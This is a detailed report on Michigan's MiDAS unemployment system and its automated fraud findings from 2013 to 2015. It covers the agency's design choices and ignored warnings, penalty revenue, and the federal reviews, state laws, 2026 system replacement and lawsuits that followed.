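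Advocates at the Michigan League for Public Policy erred in the other direction when they took the 44,000 reversals to mean that no fraud had occurred in any of those cases. The review could not establish that, but it did show that the agency had found people guilty without enough evidence. Because the agency had the burden of proving fraud, those findings were wrong even if some claimants had lied.

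Reversed fraud findings can involve different situations. Robert Kester had told the agency the truth, while Gregory Saltzman had received money he was not eligible for but had not deceived anyone.

Patti Jo Cahoo's case is less clear. The agency charged her $7,095 in overpayments and $28,380 in penalties after she failed to answer a questionnaire, then overturned the fraud finding in early 2017. Her former employer maintained that she had quit. Someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted leaving the agency's letters there unread. The reversal meant that her silence did not prove fraud, but it did not require anyone to settle why she had left her job.

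An upheld finding doesn't prove guilt either. After the agency reviewed her case, Michelle Davison, another plaintiff in the federal suit, still had to appeal, and she won in May 2017. Kristen Mendyk, a third plaintiff, signed a consent judgment in bankruptcy court admitting fraud. The agency had billed her for $32,748 in 2014, and under the judgment she agreed to pay $6,793.70, less than the alleged overpayment alone. Even an innocent person would have good reason to accept those terms.

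Some claimants did commit fraud. A bankruptcy judge refused to treat the agency's finding against the debtor Barrid Green as conclusive because the agency's procedure was too weak, but after a trial the judge agreed with the finding. Green had collected benefits for 102 weeks while working part-time for the city of Grand Rapids and certifying that he was not working. The judge held that he still owed $7,984 in benefits and $31,416 in penalties.

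### Results on appeal

Administrative law judges were already rejecting the agency's fraud findings well before the review. The auditor's February 2016 report found that they had affirmed the agency in 8 percent of misrepresentation cases and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 percent, according to FOX 17. A case that a judge sends back is still open, so the 92 percent overstates how many claimants had won outright. In cases that did not involve fraud, the judges affirmed the agency 21 percent of the time, which suggests that the agency also had trouble defending its other decisions.

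People who appeal have received the notice, and they are likely to have stronger cases than people who don't appeal, so the 92 percent figure can't be applied to all findings. As in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the rate depends heavily on the denominator. In Michigan, only 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases, about 7 percent, were resolved through appeal. Even if judges had ruled against the agency in every one, dividing by all fraud findings would have given an error rate of about 7 percent.

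The agency did not report how those 4,955 cases ended. The overall reversal rate was between 65 percent, if judges upheld the agency in all of them, and 72 percent, if they upheld it in none. The true rate is probably closer to 72 percent.

Charette reports that 64 percent of fraud claims were "in the process of being reviewed or overturned" in administrative court, but this combines pending and decided cases, so it isn't an error rate. The agency reported that judges reversed or modified 41 percent of its decisions in the year ending in September 2016. That figure covers every kind of decision, mostly after automatic fraud findings had stopped, and omits the dismissed and returned cases that the auditor included, so the drop from 92 to 41 percent doesn't measure an improvement.

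### The rise in accusations

Soon after MiDAS began operating, the number of people suspected of fraud grew fivefold from the old system's average, according to Charette. An article by University of Michigan law clinic staff and a bankruptcy lawyer, printed alongside Gerdes's paper, describes a rise of 500 percent. A 500 percent rise is strictly a sixfold increase, but the two accounts probably refer to the same change.

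The agency presented the additional cases as fraud that the old system had missed, and some of them may have been. If accusations rose to five times the old number and 30 percent survived review, the upheld accusations alone would be one and a half times the old total. MiDAS could have caught more real fraud than its predecessor while making far more unsupported findings. But this calculation mixes people with cases, and part of the increase came from searching six years of old claims, which a new system can do only once.

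Nobody carried out a comparable review of fraud findings from before October 2013, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with the 70 percent. The old procedures had faults too. The agency ruled against Green in about 2012, and in the 2010 case *Turner*, a bankruptcy judge found that the agency had decided a woman's case without first giving her a chance to contest the facts. These rulings concern procedure in individual cases and don't show how often the findings were wrong.

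### The fraud that MiDAS missed

The review covered only people whom the agency had found guilty, not claims that MiDAS had cleared or never flagged, so the amount of fraud the system missed is unknown. There is some reason to think it missed a good deal, because the outcome depended on the questionnaire. A dishonest claimant who denied intent and said the reporting rules were confusing would presumably have escaped, while an honest claimant who had moved and never saw the form would presumably have been found guilty.

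The reversal rate also does not distinguish software faults from faults in the agency's instructions. Missing records look like a technical failure, but averaging wages and treating claimants who did not respond as guilty were rules that MiDAS applied as designed. Wanda Stokes, who directed the state agency overseeing the UIA, would not say whether the system was faulty or the state had used it improperly, according to Government Technology. The rules seem to have been the main cause of the 2017 reversals, since wage averaging alone accounted for nearly three-quarters of them.

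## Why did the agency build it this way, and why were warnings not acted on?

The UIA wanted to replace an old computer system, run with fewer staff and catch more fraud. It wrote the fraud rules that caused most of the later reversals, and a senior official testified that he had advised against them. Much of the evidence on why the rules stayed in place is testimony from officials and contractors whom claimants were suing, so it calls for some caution. The testimony appears mainly in Judge Lawson's March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

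### A new system and a smaller staff

The UIA's 30-year-old mainframe ran on COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s. Charette writes that its replacement was meant to pay only people entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of a state audit, also lists better customer service, more accurate data and stronger privacy as aims. None of these aims required software to decide who had committed fraud.

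In the fall of 2012, a year before MiDAS went live, the agency laid off 450 workers, about a third of its workforce, according to *Employers* (DeSantis, 2013), an article for Michigan businesses. DeSantis attributed the layoffs to budget cuts, but these were probably the same jobs that Charette describes as a saving from MiDAS. The agency had also stopped supporting employers at hearings on disputed claims. Its director, Steve Arwood, assured the state Senate that it would resume this support for claims over $3,500.

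MiDAS took 26 months and cost $44,400,558, according to Charette, while FOX 17 reported a cost of $47 million. The agency soon called it a success and said it had come in on time and under budget.

The vendor was pleased too. A case study of FAST's work, *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency modernizes claims and tax processing*, reports that the agency's nonmonetary determinations rose by 105 percent and that it obtained another $9 million in federal funding with a smaller workforce. (Nonmonetary determinations cover every question of eligibility except whether someone earned enough to qualify.)

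Luke Shaefer, a social work professor at the University of Michigan, and Steve Gray, who directed the law school's unemployment clinic, saw the same increase as a problem. They wrote to the U.S. Department of Labor about it in May 2015, in a memo that Gerdes reprints. Their figures add up to 289,398 of these determinations in 2013 and 589,899 in 2014, a rise of 104 percent in a year when claims fell by 9 percent.

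Some of the extra determinations concerned a single dispute. Shaefer and Gray described a woman, whom they called Barbara Hills, who reported her part-time wages each week while drawing partial benefits. In two months of 2014 she received 20 determinations, ten for overpayment and ten for fraud, and was told to pay more than $60,000 in total. She had to protest each one separately, and a judge found no fraud.

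### Who did what

Clayton Tierney, who led the UIA's modernization project, testified that the agency alone decided how the logic trees worked. It gave them to FAST, which built them into the software.

FAST signed its contract in August 2011. It adapted a ready-made product called GenTAX, trained the agency's staff and maintained the system after launch. It also produced the templates for the questionnaires and notices, but witnesses disagreed about whether it helped write the text. Tierney and Susan Easton, who ran the team responsible for the forms, said FAST employees had worked on that team, but Shemin Blundell, who ran collections, testified that no contractor had any part in the content.

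CSG, a Chicago consulting company, joined the project earlier and helped the state write its request for proposals, which told bidders what to build. From about February 2010, it ran the office that kept the project on schedule. It also studied how the UIA and other states detected fraud, and advised on changes. Its chief executive, John Walsworth, said that CSG had no power to set policy, write logic trees or operate the software.

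The request for proposals required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention." The system also had to be able to issue a determination when someone had not answered a questionnaire. The agency chose full automation for fraud, though other settings were available.

### The advice the agency took

CSG gave conflicting advice on fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* sets out the main recommendations.

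| CSG's recommendation | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| Reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive | Adopted rules that required a fraud finding in many cases |
| Spread earnings over the quarter if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures | Adopted income spreading |
| Say in the questionnaire's title that it concerned fraud, and state the amounts at stake | Did neither |
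| Have an examiner review the system's recommended decision, with a manager approving any departure from it | Let MiDAS issue decisions without that review |

The agency followed the advice that made fraud easier to find but ignored most of the advice that would have helped claimants defend themselves. It also seems to have used income spreading more freely than CSG proposed. CSG presented it as a fallback for when neither side supplied usable figures, but the agency apparently flagged Khadija Cole based on an average before asking her anything.

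CSG's proposal for human review would have given busy examiners good reason to agree with the software, because they could finish a case alone if they agreed but needed a manager's approval if they disagreed. Even so, a person with some authority to object would have reviewed each case.

Even before MiDAS, CSG noted, agency policy said a fraud decision "can be rendered even if the claimant fails to respond," and CSG advised the agency to emphasize this. The logic trees made a fraud finding mandatory when a claimant did not respond. Previously, an examiner could decide that an unanswered form proved nothing.

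### Geskey's objections

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer, directed the UIA from 2008 to 2011, when the state sought bids and hired CSG. He later headed the group that handled the agency's policies and procedures. He gave conflicting testimony about whether he took that post before MiDAS went live or soon afterward.

He testified that he "recommended against the fraud finding decision trees." He wanted fraud findings to rest on "competent material and substantial evidence," and said he kept asking for changes after the agency ignored his first requests. The court record does not establish whether he raised this with Arwood, Arwood's successor Sharon Moffet-Massey, or both.

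Geskey was a defendant, and his account helped his defense. Lawson's opinion cites only Geskey's deposition as evidence of the objections. Tierney testified that he and Geskey had investigated a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud, and "did not find that to be the case." Geskey admitted that he had never reviewed whether income spreading was legal. In 2015 he drafted the agency's defense to the Labor Department of its automatic decisions.

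None of this shows that he invented the objections, since a lawyer may draft a position for an employer after losing the argument internally. His complaint also seems to have been about evidence. Someone could accept letting a computer decide cases and still think an unanswered form cannot prove intent.

### Moffet-Massey's account

Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014, six months after the launch. She received updates on MiDAS every week or two and had the authority to change it. She said she knew of no "issues" beyond the occasional hiccup, and that "it did what we thought it was to do."

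Other parts of her testimony are harder to reconcile with this. She said the agency had known by 2013 or 2014 that its fraud forms might be deficient. She also knew that the agency commonly decided cases based only on a failure to respond. The questionnaires and determinations listed her as the person who had authorized them, and Lawson found no sign that she had tried to change their content.

She did have the automatic fraud findings switched off, around August 2015. She testified that employees had told her MiDAS was attaching fraud to problems such as late filing or a failure to register for work, which usually raise only a question of overpayment. The claimants argued that federal officials had forced her to do so, but the earliest correspondence with the Labor Department on the subject in the court record dates from September.

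The claimants also argued that critical press coverage should have made her act sooner. Lawson rejected the argument because the only articles they had given him were from 2016 and 2017. Reporters had covered the accusations in 2015, but the court had no evidence of what she had read.

### Warnings from outside

The agency had direct evidence that its fraud findings were failing. Administrative law judges were rejecting most of the findings that reached them, and the judge in Robert Kester's case had blamed MiDAS sixteen months before the automatic findings stopped. The backlog of appeals of all kinds reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17, although it had started growing before MiDAS went live. Deb Fragel, who represented claimants, told the station that advocates had been telling the agency "the whole time" that its fraud findings had no merit.

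Gray gave a similar account in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. Almost every fraud case he had seen reach a judge was dismissed, and the agency often conceded that it had no evidence. He said he had tried to contact the agency but received no response. He thought the system's creators had "the right intentions" but had programmed it to presume fraud.

The agency still defended the software after federal officials told it to reopen old cases. "There's nothing wrong with the system," a spokesman said, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. He blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information and said federal deadlines prevented the agency from waiting forever.

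Employers did make mistakes. Shaefer and Gray described Amanda Balma, a nursing assistant whose employer laid her off during her pregnancy and then reported that she had taken a leave of absence. The agency accused her of fraud and demanded more than $20,000. But an employer that reported a correct quarterly total was not responsible for the weekly figures that MiDAS derived from it. Deadlines are also a weak excuse in a case like Patti Jo Cahoo's, where a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding.

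The agency's structure also kept complaints from reaching anyone who could act on them. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no say in fraud findings and learned of the problems with MiDAS only in 2017. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, employees told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The bankruptcy unit assembled files for the state's lawyers without checking whether the fraud findings in them were sound.

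The agency filed 752 suits in eastern Michigan's bankruptcy court between May 2015 and September 2016 to keep debtors from escaping fraud debts, according to a paper by Shirley Horn, a bankruptcy lawyer, printed with Gerdes's. The automatic findings had stopped more than a year before that period ended. None of the suits had reached a trial on the merits, and about two-thirds of the 586 closed suits had ended in settlements.

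### Where the penalties went

Many critics suspected that the agency wanted the money from penalties and interest. That money goes into a special account, which Gielczyk (2019) examined for the Michigan House of Representatives in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their unemployment taxes late. MiDAS went live on the first day of the 2013–14 fiscal year.

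| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Year-end balance ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 32.4 | 3.1 |
| 2011–12 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 1.9 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 1.1 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 11.6 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 159.9 |
| 2017–18 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 160.1 |

Charette writes that fraud findings and fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Gielczyk's figures show a slower rise. The account held $3.1 million two years before MiDAS went live and already had $35.1 million on launch day, partly because the state had almost stopped spending from it.

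Revenue more than doubled under MiDAS, from $26.7 million in the year before launch to $61.0 million in 2015–16. It peaked after the automatic findings ended, probably because the agency seized tax refunds and wages months after each finding.

The account grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $154.7 million in 2016. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much of the increase came from people wrongly accused. The Michigan League for Public Policy attributes most of it to wrongful collections, but that is doubtful because the refunds the agency announced in August 2017 totaled $20.8 million, about a seventh of the increase. MIRS News Service reports that part of the refund money came from the separate trust fund that pays benefits. The refunds leave out innocent people whose fraud findings were upheld in the review, so they understate the wrongful collections, though probably not by enough to support the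 league's claim.

Until 2015 the state could spend the account only on running the UIA. A law passed that year allowed it to be spent on job training too, and in 2015–16 legislators put $15.6 million into a skilled-trades program later renamed Going Pro. By 2017–18 the program was receiving $40.9 million a year from the account. Some of the money replaced ordinary tax revenue that the state had been spending on training.

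Governor Rick Snyder also signed a bill moving $10 million from an unemployment fund into the state's general budget. InsuranceNewsNet's *Snyder shifts $10M from unemployment fund to help balance budget* quotes a critic who accused him of misappropriating the money. The state could not have moved trust fund money this way, because it may use that money only for benefits.

### Was revenue the motive?

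Some evidence suggests a financial motive. According to Shaefer and Gray, a 2011 state law let the agency keep part of the money it collected in fraud cases, which had previously gone back to the trust fund. The same law raised the share of wages the agency could garnish from 20 to 50 percent and removed the need for a court order. Federal administrative funding also grew with the number of determinations, and Gray worried that the agency was producing them "to pull down more federal dollars."

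The timing fits the revenue explanation less well. The agency designed its rules before 2015, when the penalty money could pay only for the agency's own administration, and it was spending very little of that money. The wider uses came as automatic findings were ending. Lawson's two opinions describe no instruction to raise money through fraud findings. Revenue may have made officials less curious about a system that seemed to be performing well, but the record gives little reason to think it explains the logic trees.

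### Could the agency have afforded to check?

Saving money was an explicit aim, and the agency had an obvious reason to automate because it had lost a third of its staff. But it may still have been able to afford to have people review accusations of fraud.

State auditors counted 60,324 fraud determinations in the first 18 months, or about 160 per working day. Reviewing them at an hour each would have taken 20 full-time examiners, less than 5% of the number of jobs the agency had cut. Some cases would have needed calls to both the claimant and the employer. If every case had taken a full day, the agency would have needed about 160 examiners. That would have been a serious expense, though the agency could have reduced it by making fewer fraud determinations.

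The agency also had some money available. In 2013–14 legislators authorized $5.4 million from the penalty account, and the state spent $1.1 million. Gielczyk explains that federal funds were covering most of the agency's administrative costs. Cost-cutting is therefore a good explanation for the agency's general interest in automation, but a weaker one for its decision not to review fraud cases at all.

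### Did officials misread the law?

Moffet-Massey said that automatic decisions were unprecedented and that her staff had no reason to think the law prohibited them. On September 4, 2015, a Labor Department official told her that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied in writing a week later that her staff had spent "countless hours" reading federal manuals and had found no substantive limit on the practice.

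The agency may have honestly believed that its procedures followed the rules. The Labor Department did not remind states until October 2015 that staff must make fraud findings. The state auditor criticized the agency's fraud procedures but accepted that its efforts to contact claimants had met the requirements of state law and the federal handbook.

But Michigan's statute required the agency to "designate representatives who shall promptly examine claims" and determine the facts, and Lawson thought MiDAS was clearly not a designated representative. The agency's defense also did not justify the lack of evidence of intent, which was a problem whoever made the decision.

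### Whose job was it to object?

Responsibility for MiDAS was spread across many people, and several had reason to think someone else had checked it. A draft form went from a staff team to Easton, then to the legal department, Geskey and finally the director. Easton could not recall anyone discussing whether the forms gave claimants due process. Geskey had not personally reviewed the legality of certain forms. Walsworth said compliance with the law was the state's concern. FAST said it had followed the state's instructions, although its contract required its templates to meet federal and state requirements for delivering notices.

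The leadership also changed. Geskey was director when the state sought bids, Arwood when it built and launched the system, and Moffet-Massey for most of the time the state was accusing people of fraud. Moffet-Massey could regard the rules as settled before she arrived, and Arwood had left by the time most of the appeals came in.

This probably explains how defective forms got through so many approvals better than a plan to raise money would. It does not fully explain what happened to Geskey's warning. If his testimony is accurate, he reported the central fault to a director who had the power to correct it. The record does not show what answer he received.

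## What ended automatic fraud findings in Michigan, and who decides now?

The UIA switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before any court had ruled on them and before the federal government had formally objected. A federal report, a court settlement and new state laws later made it much harder for the agency to turn the feature back on and pushed it to reopen old cases.

### The summer of 2015

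In April 2015 several claimants and the Sugar Law Center sued state officials in federal court in their official capacities, so the suit was aimed at the agency's practices. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, they argued that the agency's fraud procedures were unconstitutional and asked to represent everyone in the same position.

Officials received other complaints at about the same time. Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray of the University of Michigan wrote to the U.S. Department of Labor in May. In July, the state's Auditor General told the agency that it was mishandling undeliverable mail, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

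The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, said she stopped the automatic findings in August because of her staff's warnings. The lawsuit, which had been pending for four months, may also have influenced her, but the main evidence for that is the timing.

Moffet-Massey switched off only the automatic fraud findings. MiDAS remained the agency's claims software for years and went on flagging cases. She still believed that the automatic findings had been lawful, so the agency could have resumed them if nobody had objected.

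### The Labor Department's findings

The Labor Department objected in a September 4 email to Moffet-Massey, saying that every fraud determination required a complete investigation and that the claimant must first have a chance to rebut the allegations. The official who wrote the email did not accept her answer that the federal manuals set no limit on automatic decisions.

On November 13, 2015, the Department issued a formal monitoring report. It concluded that Michigan had violated section 303 of the Social Security Act, the law that sets the conditions for federal administrative money, in six ways. The U.S. District Court listed the five that mattered to the later suit by accused claimants:

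1. The agency found willful misrepresentation without any staff member assessing credibility and intent, often because a claimant had not replied.
2. It sometimes established overpayments from estimated wages, using income spreading.
3. Its fraud questionnaires gave claimants only a limited choice of explanations.
4. Its questionnaires and fraud notices did not clearly state the issue or the reason for its suspicion.
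5. It did not monitor undeliverable email or check systematically whether claimants had opened their online accounts.

Only the first of the five findings depended on a computer making the decision. An employee can also estimate wages or send a vague notice to an inactive email address. Even if the agency was right about the federal manuals, its argument addressed only the first finding.

The agency repeated the argument anyway in its response to the report, according to the U.S. District Court. Moffet-Massey later acknowledged in testimony that federal rules prohibit automatic decisions.

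### The state audits

The Auditor General's two 2016 reports focused more on the evidence behind the decisions than on who had made them. The February report, on MiDAS, included the figures on how rarely judges upheld the agency. The agency told FOX 17 (2016) that it generally agreed with the auditors and was already acting on their findings, a much more conciliatory response than it had given the Labor Department.

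In the April report, on services to claimants, the auditors gave their most serious rating, "material condition," to the agency's handling of fraud cases. They concluded that it needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information, and to give claimants the facts and reasoning behind a fraud finding. They gave a less serious rating to its handling of undeliverable mail, which they had criticized in the same way in July 2015. The two documents may have covered the same period, so the repeated criticism doesn't prove that the agency ignored the first warning.

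### Doubts about the new reviews

The agency said trained staff had reviewed every potential fraud case since August 2015. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center disputed this, telling Michigan Public in May 2016 that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases" (*Rep. Levin*, 2016). He said he had seen dozens of hearings at which the person who signed off on an accusation told the judge they could find no basis for fraud.

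Many of those hearings may have concerned older findings, since there had been a large backlog of appeals the year before. But Blanche Jackson of Detroit told the station that the agency had accused her in 2016, well after the switch-off. She appealed and won, and then received a bill for $4,000. Her case suggests that the agency was still accusing people on weak evidence and had not fixed its billing. It doesn't show that a computer decided her case, because an examiner can also make an unsupported accusation.

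In January 2017 an agency spokesman described the new procedure to MIRS News Service, in remarks quoted by Michigan Building Trades. He said trained staff investigated and decided all fraud cases, and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. He did not say whether examiners could now depart from the old logic trees, which had bound staff as well as the software.

### Reopening the old cases

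Stopping new automatic findings did not help people the agency had already found guilty. U.S. Representative Sander Levin, a Michigan Democrat, wrote to Governor Rick Snyder in spring 2016 asking the state to review every fraud finding made since MiDAS began. The governor's office answered that state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old.

On that reading, by May 2016 the state could have reopened only the findings from about the last three months of a 22-month period. Labor Department officials rejected that reading, saying the time limit did not apply because Michigan was not complying with federal law when it made the accusations, according to WDET. Levin also warned that the state could lose its federal funding for administration.

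Federal oversight seems to have mattered more to the review than the *Zynda* lawsuit did. The agency carried out its first large review under that oversight in 2016, and by early January 2017 it had promised to review the remaining cases. The lawsuit was settled on February 2.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) presents the settlement as making permanent the reforms that the agency had adopted since 2015. It lists these commitments:

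- Staff would review fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, then about 50,000 cases affecting about 40,000 residents.
- The agency would make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, and would send fraud determinations by mail as well as email.
- It would obtain employers' wage records in a form that let it assign pay to particular weeks.
- It would keep revising its forms to explain people's rights and responsibilities.
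- It would delay collection while an appeal of a fraud finding was pending.

The pause in collection helped only people who appealed. Few claimants had done so in the MiDAS years, so better notice probably helped most claimants more. The settlement covered the agency's procedures and past findings, and people who wanted damages sued separately.

### The ban on computer-only findings

The settlement covered only the people who had sued, but a state law enacted a month earlier protected everyone. Representative Roger Victory, a Republican, had introduced the bill in October 2015, shortly before the federal monitoring report. *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, a page on the legislation tracker MichiganVotes, records that the House passed the bill 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 in December 2016. Snyder signed it on December 31, and it took effect on April 9, 2017, about 20 months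 after the agency had stopped the practice.

Under a rule added by Public Act 522, Michigan's unemployment agency may not find that a claimant made an intentional false statement "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" in information from the claimant or employer. An agency employee or agent must first "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was willful or intentional. The rule appears in two parts of the state's unemployment law, section 54 on penalties and section 62 on repayment and loss of benefits. Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 238* (2024), which took effect on July 17, 2026, slightly reworded section 62 without changing the rule's substance.

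The law requires an examiner to determine fraud "independently," and an examiner who had to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered would not be doing that. The old logic trees would therefore probably be illegal today even if a person applied them. The agency could try to argue that an unanswered questionnaire is itself evidence, so that a finding no longer rests "solely" on a discrepancy. The ban does not directly address unanswered questionnaires. The agency's reviewers decided in 2017 that a failure to reply was not evidence of lying, but that was their own rule for old cases.

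The act does not use the word "human." MichiganVotes summarized the bill as forbidding sanctions when no human being at the agency had examined the evidence, which is the natural reading. The act's term "agent" seems to let a contractor's staff examine the evidence.

The ban covers only fraud, so the agency may still use software to calculate an ordinary overpayment. But the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also restricted income spreading. It barred the agency from using prorated quarterly wages to reduce someone's weekly benefits. For benefit years beginning on or after May 1, 2017, it also requires the agency to have the employer's weekly wage figures before establishing fraud from unreported earnings. Under these rules, the agency could not have used an average to charge the hypothetical worker Ana, whose employer reported only a quarterly total, with an overpayment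 or fraud.

Public Act 522 left the old penalties in place.

### Smaller penalties

Legislators cut the penalties a year later. Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 226* (2017), which Snyder approved on December 20, 2017, applies to determinations made on or after July 1, 2018. The penalty for a first fraud finding now equals the overpayment, whatever its size, and the penalty for a repeat violation is 1.5 times the overpayment. Impostors who commit identity theft still face a penalty of four times the overpayment.

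Under these terms, Khadija Cole's penalty for 13 weeks of alleged overpayments would have been $4,706 instead of the $18,824 the agency charged her. The new rule also removed the jump in penalties at $500. Someone overpaid $499 now owes $998 in total, and someone overpaid $500 owes $1,000. Before the change, they owed $1,497 and $2,500. Michigan's penalty is still well above the federal minimum of 15 percent.

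Under the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, the rate for repeat violations applies only if the second violation occurred after the agency sent proper notice of the first. The agency could not now treat findings about weeks before the first notice as repeat violations for someone like the woman Shaefer and Gray called Barbara Hills, who received ten fraud determinations in two months.

A fraud finding still cancels the claimant's benefits for that year. State law gives the agency three years to demand repayment, but the limit has an exception for people who made intentional false statements. It would therefore give claimants little protection if the agency again searched six years of old claims.

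Claimants have gained more from changes to notice and reopening. When the agency finds fraud, it must now ask the state's motor vehicle and tax authorities and the U.S. Postal Service for other addresses, then send the determination to both the most recent one and the address on file. The agency also has up to three years to reconsider a fraud finding for good cause, rather than the one year allowed for other decisions. If the three-year limit had applied in May 2016, the state could not have used it to refuse to review a MiDAS finding, because the system had been running for less than three years.

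### Appeals and waivers since July 2026

The 2024 act changed appeals and repayment as well as the wording of the ban. The governor signed it in January 2025, but these changes did not take effect until July 2026.

A claimant or employer with several disputes can now ask for a single hearing before an administrative law judge. Previously, Barbara Hills could have faced as many as 20 hearings. The agency must combine the cases if the person requested a review of each additional determination at least 30 days earlier, or has appealed the result of that review on time or with good cause for being late. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Law Changes* says the cases will be combined "if approved," which makes it sound more discretionary than the act does.

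The change saves people hearings but not paperwork. Someone in Hills's position would still have to protest all 20 determinations, each within 30 days.

The act also made it easier for people who were overpaid innocently to avoid repayment. State law has three kinds of waiver:

- **Hardship.** The claimant's household must have had average net income and cash assets at or below 150 percent of the federal poverty guidelines over the previous six months. Unemployment and welfare benefits do not count as income. Cash counts only above $100,000 in a checking or savings account.
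- **Agency error.** The overpayment resulted from the agency's administrative or clerical mistake.
- **Wrong wage information.** The claimant gave incorrect figures without meaning to mislead, and the employer gave none or gave inaccurate ones.

A claimant with no wages and $40,000 in savings who lives on unemployment benefits would have no countable income or assets and should qualify for a hardship waiver. People may apply up to four times in a calendar year, instead of once every six months as before, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Streamlined appeals, expanded access to waivers among key changes* (2026). They cannot reapply until the decision on their earlier application is final, so an appeal could take up much of the year.

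A waiver may not return money that the agency has already collected. A hardship waiver applies only from the date of the application. A waiver for agency error now applies from the date of the error, whereas under the 2016 law waivers did not apply to payments already made. The agency must check for itself whether the error and wage-information waivers apply before it starts collecting, and must send the claimant its conclusion with an explanation of appeal rights. It says it will not begin collection until the claimant has exhausted any appeals over a waiver.

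Claimants who intentionally made a false statement cannot get any of the waivers. An examiner who wrongly finds fraud therefore exposes the claimant to a penalty and denies them a waiver that an innocent claimant could now get quite easily.

### MiUI

MiDAS remained in use for more than a decade after the scandal. In May 2022, state auditors completed another audit of it and of the Michigan Web Account Manager (MiWAM), the website where claimants managed their accounts. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said the existing system kept it from making changes quickly, and in November 2022 it announced that it had chosen Deloitte to replace MiDAS. Deloitte's system, uFACTS, was to cost $78 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).

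The new platform, MiUI, went fully live on November 9, 2026. It appears to be the product of that contract, although the Daily Press's *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) describes it as the replacement for MiWAM and does not mention MiDAS.

Claimants use MiUI to file claims, log job searches and certify that they are still eligible, and employers use it to report wages and pay taxes. Briscoe (2026) reported in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. The agency has also promoted the platform's "robust anti-fraud capabilities," but its launch announcement doesn't explain what they are.

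The ban applies to those features, whatever they do. MiUI may compare records, flag a claim and send a questionnaire, but an employee or agent has to examine the facts before the agency can find fraud. The law does not specify how long the examination must take or what record the examiner must leave.

Several features of the launch relate to problems from 2013. The agency moved current and historical account information into MiUI. After a similar move from the old mainframe, records turned out to be missing in some fraud cases. MiUI has been running for less than a month, so it is too early to know whether this transfer went better. The agency has also shut down its automated telephone system and stopped taking new claims by phone, which makes claimants more dependent on an online account. Its customer service lines remain open.

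Claimants now certify every week instead of every two weeks, and since July they have had to report at least three job-search activities a week, up from one. More frequent reports may help people remember what they earned, but not those who, like Theresa Martin, are paid every two weeks and split each check in half.

The switch to weekly reporting has already produced questionnaires about late certification. The agency warned that some people would receive them because of the switch or system downtime, and urged them to answer promptly. It promised to review each case individually and expected to excuse most delays. The questionnaires concern lateness, not fraud, but they will give an early indication of how the agency treats people who don't reply.

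Representative Mai Xiong, a Democrat, and 38 co-sponsors introduced a group of bills in December 2025 that would require more due process and human review in fraud cases, according to an AI-generated summary on MichiganVotes. By contrast, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5098* (2025), introduced two months earlier, would forbid the agency to stop using its fraud detection software for any period, except for routine maintenance.

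House Bill 5098 would leave the ban on computer-only findings in place, since software can detect a discrepancy without deciding a case. But the bill does not make clear where detection ends. Judge Lawson called MiDAS the agency's "fraud-detection software" in an opinion that also described how the system found people guilty. If the bill became law, a director who wanted to switch off a faulty function, as Moffet-Massey did in 2015, might first have to show that it was not part of the software the law required her to keep running.

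## Could the people accused win damages?

Some could, but few did. In January 2024 a state judge approved a $20 million settlement between the UIA and people whose money it had seized, with payments due to 3,206 of them. The same month, four plaintiffs in a federal suit settled for $180,000 with two of the companies that had worked on MiDAS. Both suits ended before trial, so neither produced a final ruling on whether the agency's procedures had violated the Constitution.

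### What the accused lost

The refunds the agency announced in 2017 returned money it had taken but did not compensate anyone for a bankruptcy, an eviction or two years of smaller paychecks. People who wanted that compensation had to sue.

Many of the debts were large for people who had recently been out of work. Labor Department investigators found that most of the agency's recovery actions were for more than $10,000, many for more than $50,000 and some for more than $180,000. Judge Batchelder of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan, reported these figures in her 2023 dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, available on FindLaw.

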